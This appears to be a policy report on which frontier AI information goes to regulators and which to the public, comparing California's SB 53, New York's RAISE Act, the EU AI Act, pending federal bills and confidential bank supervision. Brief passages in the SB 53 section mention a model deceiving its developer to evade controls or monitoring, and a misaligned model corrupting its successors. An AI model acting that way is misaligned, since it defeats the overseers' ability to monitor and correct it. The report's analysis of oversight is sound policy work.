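# Which information about frontier AI models should go to regulators and which to the public

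## What is tiered disclosure, and what does it try to balance?

Tiered disclosure means giving different groups different amounts of information about the same thing. Everyone gets a summary, a few people who have agreed to conditions get more detail, and only a public authority gets the most sensitive material. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models already sort information this way, partly by choice and partly because California and the European Union now require some of it. These companies know things about their models that nobody can learn by using them. Some of that knowledge would show whether the models are safe, some would help an attacker or a competitor, and often the same page of a test report would do both.

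The clearest example comes from biology. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos 5. A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic had run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, and judged the results consistent with the model giving "specific, actionable information" relevant to known biological and chemical weapons, enough to save even experts substantial time. On a virology test that includes images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. In a defensive exercise, teams of biologists working with the model had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease beat all three teams that had one.

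When a test finds that a model gives weapons-relevant help, there are three things that regulators or the public might be told: the result (that the model helps, and by how much), the method testers used to establish it, and the exact prompts that drew out the help. Anthropic published scores and an outline of its methods, but it has not published the biological sequences and objectives in two tests it ran with the company Dyno Therapeutics, so they cannot have appeared in any model's training data. Prompts are the hardest case because a set that reliably draws out weapons-relevant help is partway to a recipe, yet a biologist who wanted to check Anthropic's reading of its scores would need to see at least a few of them.

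Anthropic also restricted access to the model itself. It sold Mythos 5 to the public only as Claude Fable 5, which has filters on biology requests, and planned to give vetted users access to the unfiltered biological abilities. It kept this split for the successor, Mythos 5.1. Tiered access to a model is a separate decision from tiered disclosure about it, so a developer can be strict about one and lax about the other.

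### What a developer knows

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The term moves with the technology: Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as examples, and newer models have long since overtaken both. Model internals are what a developer knows about a model that a user cannot see. The main kinds are these:

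- Weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has them can run the model and alter it, which includes stripping out its safeguards.
- Training methods and data, meaning how the developer built the model and from what. For Mythos 5, the DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count (how many weights there are), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.
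- Test results, including results from early versions that the developer never released.
- Safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and protection against theft, together with their known weaknesses.
- Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, often before or without public release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, single out work such as AI research and the generation of training data, where a misaligned or compromised model could corrupt its successors.
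- Incidents, the occasions when a model or a safeguard failed.

When developers have chosen what to publish about their models, they have done so unevenly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index of 14 major developers, in which the average score for public transparency was 47% on risks, 31% on measures to reduce those risks and 15% on the effects of models in use.

### Who can receive it, and on what terms

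A tier is a group of recipients who get the same information under the same conditions. The public is the widest tier, and nobody can take back information once it is public. Developers therefore often redact documents, removing passages before publishing them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) opens with a notice that the internal version contains more on proprietary matters, information that could enable "threat actors" and unfinished analysis. Such a notice has some value because readers know that something is missing and roughly why.

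Vetted outsiders are researchers, auditors and testers who accept conditions such as confidentiality in return for more access than the public gets. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw non-public material when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, and then published its own opinion (METR, 2026). An embedded evaluator goes further, working inside a developer with access close to an employee's. How much to tell the public afterwards is a separate choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes four levels: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report.

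A supervisor is a public body that inspects a company continuously and can act on what it finds. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills describes bank supervisors' powers that an AI supervisor might copy. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level, assess new products before launch and demand changes. Documents that reach a public body become government records, which anyone may request under a freedom of information law, subject to the law's exemptions.

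Some material may be too dangerous to put on a government's computers. A regulator's staff can instead read it on the developer's premises, on the developer's machines, and leave without a copy. This gives the regulator a less complete record, so its staff will find it harder to prove a year later what the material said, or to brief their successors.

Proposals for AI research contain similar tiers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes tiers that run from full publication through redacted publication to controlled access for vetted third parties. The last tier is for material that no outsider may see yet. Researchers register now that it exists and why they are withholding it, and release it once the danger has fallen.

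Disclosure is also only one way of controlling a company. With a rule, lawmakers fix in advance what every company must do, for instance "do not release a model above this score without filters", and whether a company has broken the rule does not depend on who notices. An inspection gives an official private information, and the official decides how to respond. Publication gives everyone the information, and any pressure on the company comes from customers, journalists, scientists, investors and voters. Wills argues that frontier AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and therefore favours inspection, but accepts that official discretion can be arbitrary and can leave companies unsure how to comply.

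### Leakage risk, accountability and trust

Leakage risk is the chance that information spreads beyond the people meant to have it, multiplied by the harm if it does. With publication the chance is one, so only the harm matters. In a narrower tier, the chance grows with the number of people who hold the document. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. With ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and with a hundred it is about 63%. The size of a tier therefore matters as much as the character of the people in it. A supervisor also holds several companies' secrets in one place, which Wills warns could make it a target for hackers.

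When weighing disclosure, only the harm it adds beyond what people already know should count. Bommasani and colleagues apply this to trade secrets, where publishing what competitors have already worked out does a company little harm. They also apply it to security, where general facts about a risk can usually be public, especially if other models have shown the same risk, while specific vulnerabilities need careful handling and advance notice to whoever can fix them. In biology, the harm is not purely theoretical. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who read the company's findings before publication and took them as real-world support for the fear that bad actors are covertly trying to use advanced AI. Another expert in the article said nobody knew whether the research was meant for weapons.

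Accountability depends on who can detect a failure and get it corrected, whether the failure is the company's or the supervisor's. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The public knows about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report in August 2026. No test score in a system card would have revealed it. An arrangement in which only the company can detect such a failure is weak, even if the company is candid. Questioning the company afterwards is a poor substitute for outside detection. In 2026, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic a second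 time about three security incidents because the company had not fully answered its questions, including whether it had told any government body, affected party or the public.

Supervisors can also fail by becoming too deferential to the companies they oversee. Wills thinks this danger is acute where those companies pay far higher salaries than the supervisor does. If the supervisor is the only outsider who knows the facts, nobody else outside the company is in a position to notice the failure.

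Someone must also check how information is assigned to tiers. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal for a leading machine-learning conference, treats gaming as a basic weakness of any tiered scheme, since authors can label material as sensitive just to avoid the work of publishing it. It recommends a confidential panel that checks these labels and can overrule them.

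Trust here means that outsiders have good grounds for confidence, not just that they feel confident. The same NeurIPS proposal applies this strictly. If researchers will not share the evidence for a claim even in confidence, the claim may stay in the paper but no longer counts as strong support. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what a vetted outsider can add. Anthropic had argued in its risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, which had seen more than the public had, did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Readers still have to take METR's word for whatever part of its judgement rests on private documents, but its willingness to disagree in public is a reason to do so.

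For the Mythos 5 findings, these aims conflict. If Anthropic published everything, including the prompts, any biologist could check the work and no official could suppress it, but the company would also be giving everyone the requests that succeeded. If it told only a regulator, a leak would be much less likely, and the regulator could still insist on better filters. But the public would not learn about the danger or the response to it, and could not judge whether the regulator was diligent or was serving the industry's interests.

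Developers can compromise by publishing scores without the test content, but scores can be close to meaningless on their own. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the biological tests in earlier model cards and found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the automatically graded question sets, which usually come with sample questions. For the other kinds of test, developers had given too little information to show what a given level of performance meant. Publishing a score alone also carries some risk, since a malicious reader learns which model to try.

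Splitting a finding sometimes works better than that. Anthropic stated publicly that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unfiltered biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights. This gives the public important information about the company's security while revealing very little about where a thief should start.

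### The 2024 commitments and what they left open

The AI Seoul Summit produced an early international statement of tiered disclosure. On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that it and South Korea had secured voluntary safety commitments from 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government had added more companies by February 2025. In Commitment VII of the text (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they assess and manage severe risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". If they cannot publish details, they should still share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

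Much depends on those last two words. The companies did not agree on a list of what should be public and what should go only to governments, or on anyone to check how a company decides. A home government is the government of the country where the company has its headquarters, so a country that merely uses the models has no particular claim to the fuller version. Each company also judges for itself whether the public benefit of disclosure justifies revealing its secrets. In February 2026, Anthropic gave nearly the same two grounds for the redactions in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It said it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, and commercially sensitive text whose release the public benefit did not justify. It promised to share the redacted passages with some external reviewers. Its current safety policy goes further, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP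 v3.0*, and calls for an independent review when a "highly capable" model's risk report is "significantly redacted", but Anthropic decides whether the redactions are significant.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, tried to specify who should receive which information before a company starts to train a model. The paper covers eight items: the dates of training, the computing power, the training data, the expected capabilities, the plan for monitoring risks during training, the location and ownership of the computing clusters, the security measures, and the teams that will test the model, with the time and resources they will have. Belfield gives fairly definite answers for only two. A company could tell the public whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments and give the government the specifics. It can also make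 the testers' names public, since developers tend to publish them afterwards. Belfield says that disclosure of the monitoring plan needs careful calibration. For the other five items, he describes the commercial concern and the social benefit and concludes that they must be weighed against each other.

The paper does not settle where to draw the line, but two of its arguments narrow the dispute. First, hiding a large computing cluster's location protects less and less, because satellites can often pick out its power supply and the biggest clusters only make economic sense for training frontier models. Second, computing power, data and training time together predict roughly how capable a model should be, so a government that holds all three figures can question a company whose forecast does not fit. This is a reason to give one recipient all the figures, since splitting them across tiers by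 sensitivity would prevent the check.

Later proposals keep the Seoul outline but disagree about which information should go where. Bommasani and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They would send trade secrets to government, assuming government can keep them safe. Charnock and colleagues would publish summaries and reserve sensitive detail for trusted third parties and regulators. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted much the same, and some added that different bodies should be told about different threats, depending on their clearance and legal mandate. They also warned that, under any such scheme, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information unless those who report it have some legal protection.

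### Three comparisons from finance

Financial regulators have had to divide sensitive information between officials and the public for much longer. Bank supervisors read a bank's internal records, and what they write or obtain in doing so is confidential supervisory information (CSI), which neither they nor the bank may freely publish. Regulators also run stress tests, which estimate a bank's losses and remaining capital in a hypothetical severe recession, and publish results for individual banks. Securities law, by contrast, starts from a presumption of disclosure. When a company with publicly traded shares gives any investor material information (what a reasonable investor would consider important in deciding to buy or sell), it must generally give it to all investors at once.

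## Who must be told what under the laws in force?

The main disclosure rules for frontier developers are the European Union's, which have applied since August 2025, California's, which have applied since January 2026, and New York's, which begin on 1 January 2027. All three make some information public and give some only to officials. In California and New York, developers must publish most of what they have to disclose, and they send a state agency a few kinds of confidential report. EU officials can see far more than the state agencies can, but the EU requires developers to publish very little about safety. None of the three regimes entitles outside researchers to documents that the public cannot see.

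### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as "large" and has further duties if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which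 the developer treats an ability as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. Every report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

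SB 53 does not require summaries to include scores, methods or sample questions, so a much less detailed card than Anthropic's for Mythos 5 could still comply. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, includes the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. The main protection against an empty summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue a large developer for a violation, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation.

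Developers can redact either document to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. But SB 53 does not require them to send the full text to anyone. An official who doubted a redaction would first need grounds for suspicion, and would then probably have to sue to see the original.

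The confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the agency that coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only the confidential reports cover models that a company keeps for itself, because the transparency report is due only when the company makes a model available to others. All frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

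Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

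Apart from deception, nothing is reportable until it has caused harm. A developer whose weights were stolen would not have to tell OES until someone was hurt. Anthropic's long failure to run its biological filters on its feedback platforms would probably not have been reportable either, although officials might want to hear about such a failure early. Singer and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

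SB 53 exempts the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's freedom of information law. The California Legislature's stated reason was that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. OES may pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

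From 1 January 2027, OES must also write a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. SB 53 only requires OES to send this report to the Legislature and the Governor, although people often describe it as public. The exemption from records requests does not mention the report, so a journalist could at least ask for a copy.

OES reads what developers send it but, unlike a bank supervisor, has no power under SB 53 to inspect their offices, question their staff or demand more documents. Information that developers do not send may come from their employees instead. The law protects employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues inside the company, but it does not list journalists as recipients. To be protected, employees must work on the risk of critical safety incidents and reasonably believe there is a specific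 and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds, four kinds of incident, two public documents and grounds for redaction as SB 53. Developers must likewise explain redactions and keep the originals for five years. Unlike SB 53, the amendment requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

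In New York, the confidential reports go instead to a new office that the state is setting up inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. Developers each pay a proportional share of the office's costs. They have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident from when they determine, or know enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Summaries of internal-use risk are again due every three months, but a developer that wants another schedule needs the office's agreement.

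Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office and renew it every two years. In it, privately held developers must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more. The office publishes a list of the developers that have filed. Its first yearly report on incidents, again anonymised, is due on 1 January 2028 and goes to the Governor and leading legislators.

New York's freedom of information law exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments, but the exemption refers to assessments sent under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, but a requester could argue that it doesn't cover the assessments.

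New York's more important difference is that the office can make rules. It may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so it could expand disclosure to regulators or the public without a new law. But the amended Act lacks employee protections like California's. Other states are moving in the same direction. Singer and colleagues note that Illinois has adopted a similar approach, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists related measures in Michigan and Massachusetts.

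### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers every provider of a general-purpose AI model and adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 53 separates information by audience more explicitly than either state law.

The fullest version is technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models. Developers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training methods, training data, computing power and energy use. For a model with systemic risk, it also covers how the developer tested the model and the results. The AI Office can therefore request much of what Anthropic has kept from the public about how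 it built Mythos 5.

Companies that build products on a model are a separate category of recipient, one that the American laws lack. They must receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties, subject to protection for trade secrets. For instance, a hospital software company needs to know a model's limitations, even if it has no use for details about how the model was trained.

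Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the AI Office's template, the summary lists the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped text, normally the top 10% of domains by volume. This is useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a developer copied its articles, but it hardly helps anyone judge whether the model could assist with a weapon. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

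Most of what Europeans can read about safety comes from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. Signatories with systemic-risk models must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time they release a model, or shortly afterwards in some cases. They may redact it only where national security law requires. The report explains why the developer considers the risk acceptable and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples let AI Office staff begin to check what a score means, which outsiders often cannot do from a published model card.

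Signatories publish only a summary of the report, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code treats safety frameworks the same way, while in California frameworks are public from the start, apart from redactions. Europeans may still benefit from California's stricter rule, since anyone can read a framework on a company's website.

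Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. They can still exchange information with other authorities and issue warnings. This duty of confidentiality is narrower than the blanket exemption in the two states' laws. Under a separate regulation, anyone in the EU can request Commission documents, and the Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest outweighs the harm.

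The Commission has also been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading information or refusing access. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers make the AI Office more like a supervisor than either state agency is, although the Act does not require it to keep staff at a developer's offices or inspect regularly.

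The table sets out who receives each item. "Public" in the American columns allows for redactions.

| Item | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Public | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary (Code) |
| Risk assessment and test results for a released model | Public, as a summary | Public, as a summary | AI Office in full; public summary where necessary (Code) |
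| Architecture and training methods | No duty | No duty | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model | No duty | No duty | Those companies |
| Training data | Public documentation, under a separate law | No duty in the RAISE Act | Public summary; more detail for the AI Office |
| Risk from internal use | OES, every three months | Department of Financial Services, every three months | No separate periodic report |
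| Serious incident | OES, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm (Code) |
| Yearly summary of incidents | Governor and Legislature | Governor and leading legislators | No equivalent duty |

### One theft under three regimes

Suppose a company sells a frontier model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code. On Monday 1 March 2027 it discovers that someone has copied the model's weights. On 15 March the thief uses the model to attack a hospital in France, a patient dies, and the company learns that day that its model was involved.

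The AI Office is the first to be told. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code lists the copying of weights as an example, so the report is due by 6 March. The company does not yet have to tell either state, because nobody has been hurt. For those nine days, the thief has the model and the AI Office knows, but officials in the company's own country may not.

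The death changes the company's reporting duties in the United States. If other patients are in imminent danger, the company must alert a suitable authority by 16 March. It must also report to New York's office by 18 March and to California's OES by 30 March. These two state reports need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The AI Office must receive a report on the death within ten days, by 25 March, then updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

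None of these rules obliges the company to tell the public that its weights were stolen, though it may not lie about how it manages catastrophic risk. If it materially changes its framework because of the theft, it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and an attentive reader might guess the cause. The incident would appear in the yearly state reports in early 2028, without the company's name. The hospital, the police or a journalist would probably reveal it much sooner, and other laws on data breaches or securities might force the company to disclose it. Still, other developers would have good reason to want the news within days, since the same thief may be trying to break into their systems, and no regime guarantees them a warning.

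### What the pending federal bills would change

Three bills before the US Congress would add a federal recipient of information about frontier models: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

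FRONTIER comes closest to the state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised. Developers would publish a transparency report for each new model, and could redact it on grounds that include protecting "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground found in neither state's law. They would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, and large developers would also send the Under Secretary reports of catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*, adds that the July bill set a 72-hour deadline, created a public register of large developers and gave the Commerce Department details of their ownership. Three of the bill's four triggers for an incident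 report required no harm, so officials would have heard of more near misses than under the state laws.

Much of the system would depend on a recipient that does not exist yet. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill established the Under Secretary's post in a single line of its definitions and left that official to set the rules for submitting and handling assessment reports. Those rules would determine how many people see a confidential report.

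Under MONITOR, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations for testing, so private organisations as well as the government would hold sensitive test material. SAFE would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the government require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, which officials could hardly enforce without detailed information about unreleased models. Hashim and colleagues compare what the regulator could do under each bill but don't say what it would have to publish. That omission matters most for MONITOR and SAFE, because the public would learn from a blocked release that officials objected, but not why. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, complains in its blueprint *Responsible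 Innovation at the Frontier* that the Trump administration already stops releases on unspecified criteria.

A federal law could also change what the states learn. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, but California's OES may accept an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, even if California gets no report under it. New York can do the same, but developers must still send its office a copy. A federal reporting system might therefore leave California, home to many of these companies, less well informed than New York.

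### A proposal for reports on automated research

ARI's blueprint would keep safety frameworks and test results public and add a new stream of confidential reports only on how far AI is automating AI research. ARI singles this out for three reasons. Automated research could speed up every other danger, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and nobody outside the companies can see whether automation is producing runaway progress or stalling. The evidence is in internal deployments, which companies have reasons to keep private.

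Each covered developer would file a quarterly report with figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research and the share of the AI's output that a person examined. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' time the AI had replaced, would only supplement these figures. Developers would also have to report whether reviewers had the time and information to assess the work, and whether they could step in before the results fed into further research. After a material change in automation, a developer would have four business days to file an extra report.

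ARI adapts this timetable from US securities law, which requires listed companies to file a quarterly report (Form 10-Q) and to announce major events on Form 8-K. Unlike those public filings, ARI's would be confidential and protected from freedom of information requests. The public would get a yearly aggregate report from the regulator, and summaries only for the category on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to people outside government.

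There is a good case for withholding the detailed figures, since a competitor could learn from them where automation is worthwhile. The case for withholding the overall level of automation is weaker. Only a handful of companies would be covered, and an aggregate across them could hide that one had almost stopped checking its AI's work. Whether the public learned of this would depend on how much detail the regulator required in the safety summaries, which ARI leaves open.

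## How does confidential bank supervision work?

Three federal agencies examine banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises the remaining state-chartered banks and the companies that own banks. Examiners can see almost everything inside a bank, but the public usually learns of a serious problem only when an agency issues a formal order, which may come long after examiners found the problem.

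### From the first visit to a public order

Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) visit a national bank every 12 months, or every 18 months if the bank is eligible for the longer cycle. A new rule could make nearly 200 more banks eligible for the longer cycle, according to Law360's *Regulators Expand Examination Cycle For More Banks*.

Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Here they would probably ask for loan files, property valuations, board minutes and the bank's own forecasts of losses. The bank can give them its lawyers' advice and keep the right to withhold it from everyone else. In July 2026 the agencies said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material, partly by reviewing it on site, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*.

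The examiners discover that the bank still values the buildings as if they were full. They put their findings in a report of examination and give the bank a CAMELS rating. The letters stand for capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Examiners score each from 1 (strong) to 5 (deficiencies critical enough to threaten the bank's survival), then choose an overall score on the same scale. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) explains that the overall score is a judgement, not an average, and that the management score carries extra weight. If this bank gets 3s for asset quality and management and 2s for everything else, the average is 2.3, but examiners could still give it a 3 overall.

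More than 8,500 institutions receive CAMELS ratings, which they generally may not publish. A rating of 3 is unsatisfactory, and a bank rated 3, 4 or 5 faces limits on its transactions, higher deposit insurance charges and possible enforcement action. In 2026 the agencies proposed to focus the ratings on material financial risk and stop giving management extra weight, but they would keep these consequences.

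Examiners can also demand a correction privately, by issuing a "matter requiring attention". The OCC and FDIC narrowed the grounds for doing so in a joint rule that took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). Examiners can now issue one only for a violation of banking law or an imprudent practice, according to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The practice must have already materially harmed the bank's finances, or be reasonably expected to harm them or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk of loss. The outdated valuations would probably qualify. For lesser weaknesses, examiners can only offer a "supervisory observation", which the bank may decline to act on and need not show to its board. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted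 comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

A bank that thinks its examiners are wrong can appeal. National banks appeal to the OCC's ombudsman. In August 2026, the FDIC set up an Office of Supervisory Appeals for the banks it supervises. The office has a panel of three officials with experience in both supervision and banking (Sanneh, *FDIC launches supervisory appeals panel*).

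If the bank neither appeals nor updates its valuations, the OCC can ask it to sign a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that stays private. The next step is a formal order. One ground for an order is an "unsafe or unsound practice". Unless the practice has already caused harm, the OCC must show that harm is likely, whereas for a private demand it need only be reasonably foreseeable. Banks often consent to an order instead of fighting it. While the two sides negotiate, the draft is confidential and the bank may not release it. Once both have signed, the order is public. An agency can delay publishing a final order for a reasonable time only if publication would seriously threaten the bank's safety.

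Customers could then read the order. They still could not read the examination report, the rating or the private demands that came before it.

### What the public sees meanwhile

Until the order comes out, an outsider who wants to judge the bank has to rely on other sources:

- Quarterly financial reports, known as call reports. Each bank reports its loans, deposits, income, capital and overdue debts, and anyone can look up the figures.
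- Any final enforcement orders from earlier cases.
- Evaluations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend throughout the areas where they take deposits, including poorer neighbourhoods. The agencies publish each bank's rating.
- Stress test results, for the largest banks, and disclosures to investors, for banks with publicly traded shares.

The call reports would show that the bank had lent a lot against commercial property, but not that its valuations were out of date, because the bank prepares the reports itself. Developers also write their own transparency reports, which will seldom reveal a danger that the developer has overlooked.

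The community lending rating is an exception to this secrecy. The same agencies rate a bank's lending to its community and its financial health, but they publish only the community lending rating. A poor community lending rating may embarrass a bank, but it gives depositors no reason to withdraw their money.

### Who controls the information

Under current rules, the OCC owns its confidential supervisory information (CSI), including copies that a bank holds. A bank needs the OCC's approval to share CSI with anyone except its directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases consultants. The FDIC's current rules are stricter, requiring the agency's approval even for routine sharing with outside lawyers and accountants, according to its *Disclosure of Information* (2026), which proposes revising those rules.

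In a similar proposal from August, the OCC (2026) uses a business plan as an example of what would count as confidential supervisory information (CSI). The copy on the bank's computers would not be CSI, so the bank could generally share it, but a copy given to examiners would be. Documents that a bank prepares in response to examiners would be CSI wherever they were kept. If an AI supervisor adopted this rule, a developer could still publish its own test results, but not the supervisor's assessment of them.

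In court, the bank examination privilege lets an agency withhold its examiners' opinions and its exchanges with a bank. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank cannot waive it, even by disclosing a document. But courts generally do not apply it to purely factual material, and a judge can order disclosure of privileged material if the need is great enough. The OCC's model court order requires the parties to file the records in sealed envelopes, use them only in that case and certify at the end that they have destroyed them.

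A journalist or researcher might instead request the records under FOIA, the federal freedom of information law. FOIA's Exemption 8 lets agencies withhold material in, or related to, reports on the examination, operation or condition of a financial institution. Courts read the exemption broadly. In a 2014 case that the law firm Williams & Connolly brought against the OCC, the court concluded that it covers any document with a logical connection to such a report. The OCC treats examination reports as confidential even after the bank has closed. But the exemption doesn't require secrecy, so an agency could often release more if it wanted to.

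The penalty for disclosing CSI without permission is less clear. The OCC's current rule refers to a criminal statute on theft of government property, which carries fines and prison, but the agency now doubts that the statute normally applies. In *United States v. Blaszczak* (an appeals court decision from 2022), the Justice Department accepted that confidential government information typically counts as property under fraud law only if it has economic value to the agency that holds it. The department said a related analysis applied to the theft statute. An examination report's value to the OCC is mainly regulatory rather than economic.

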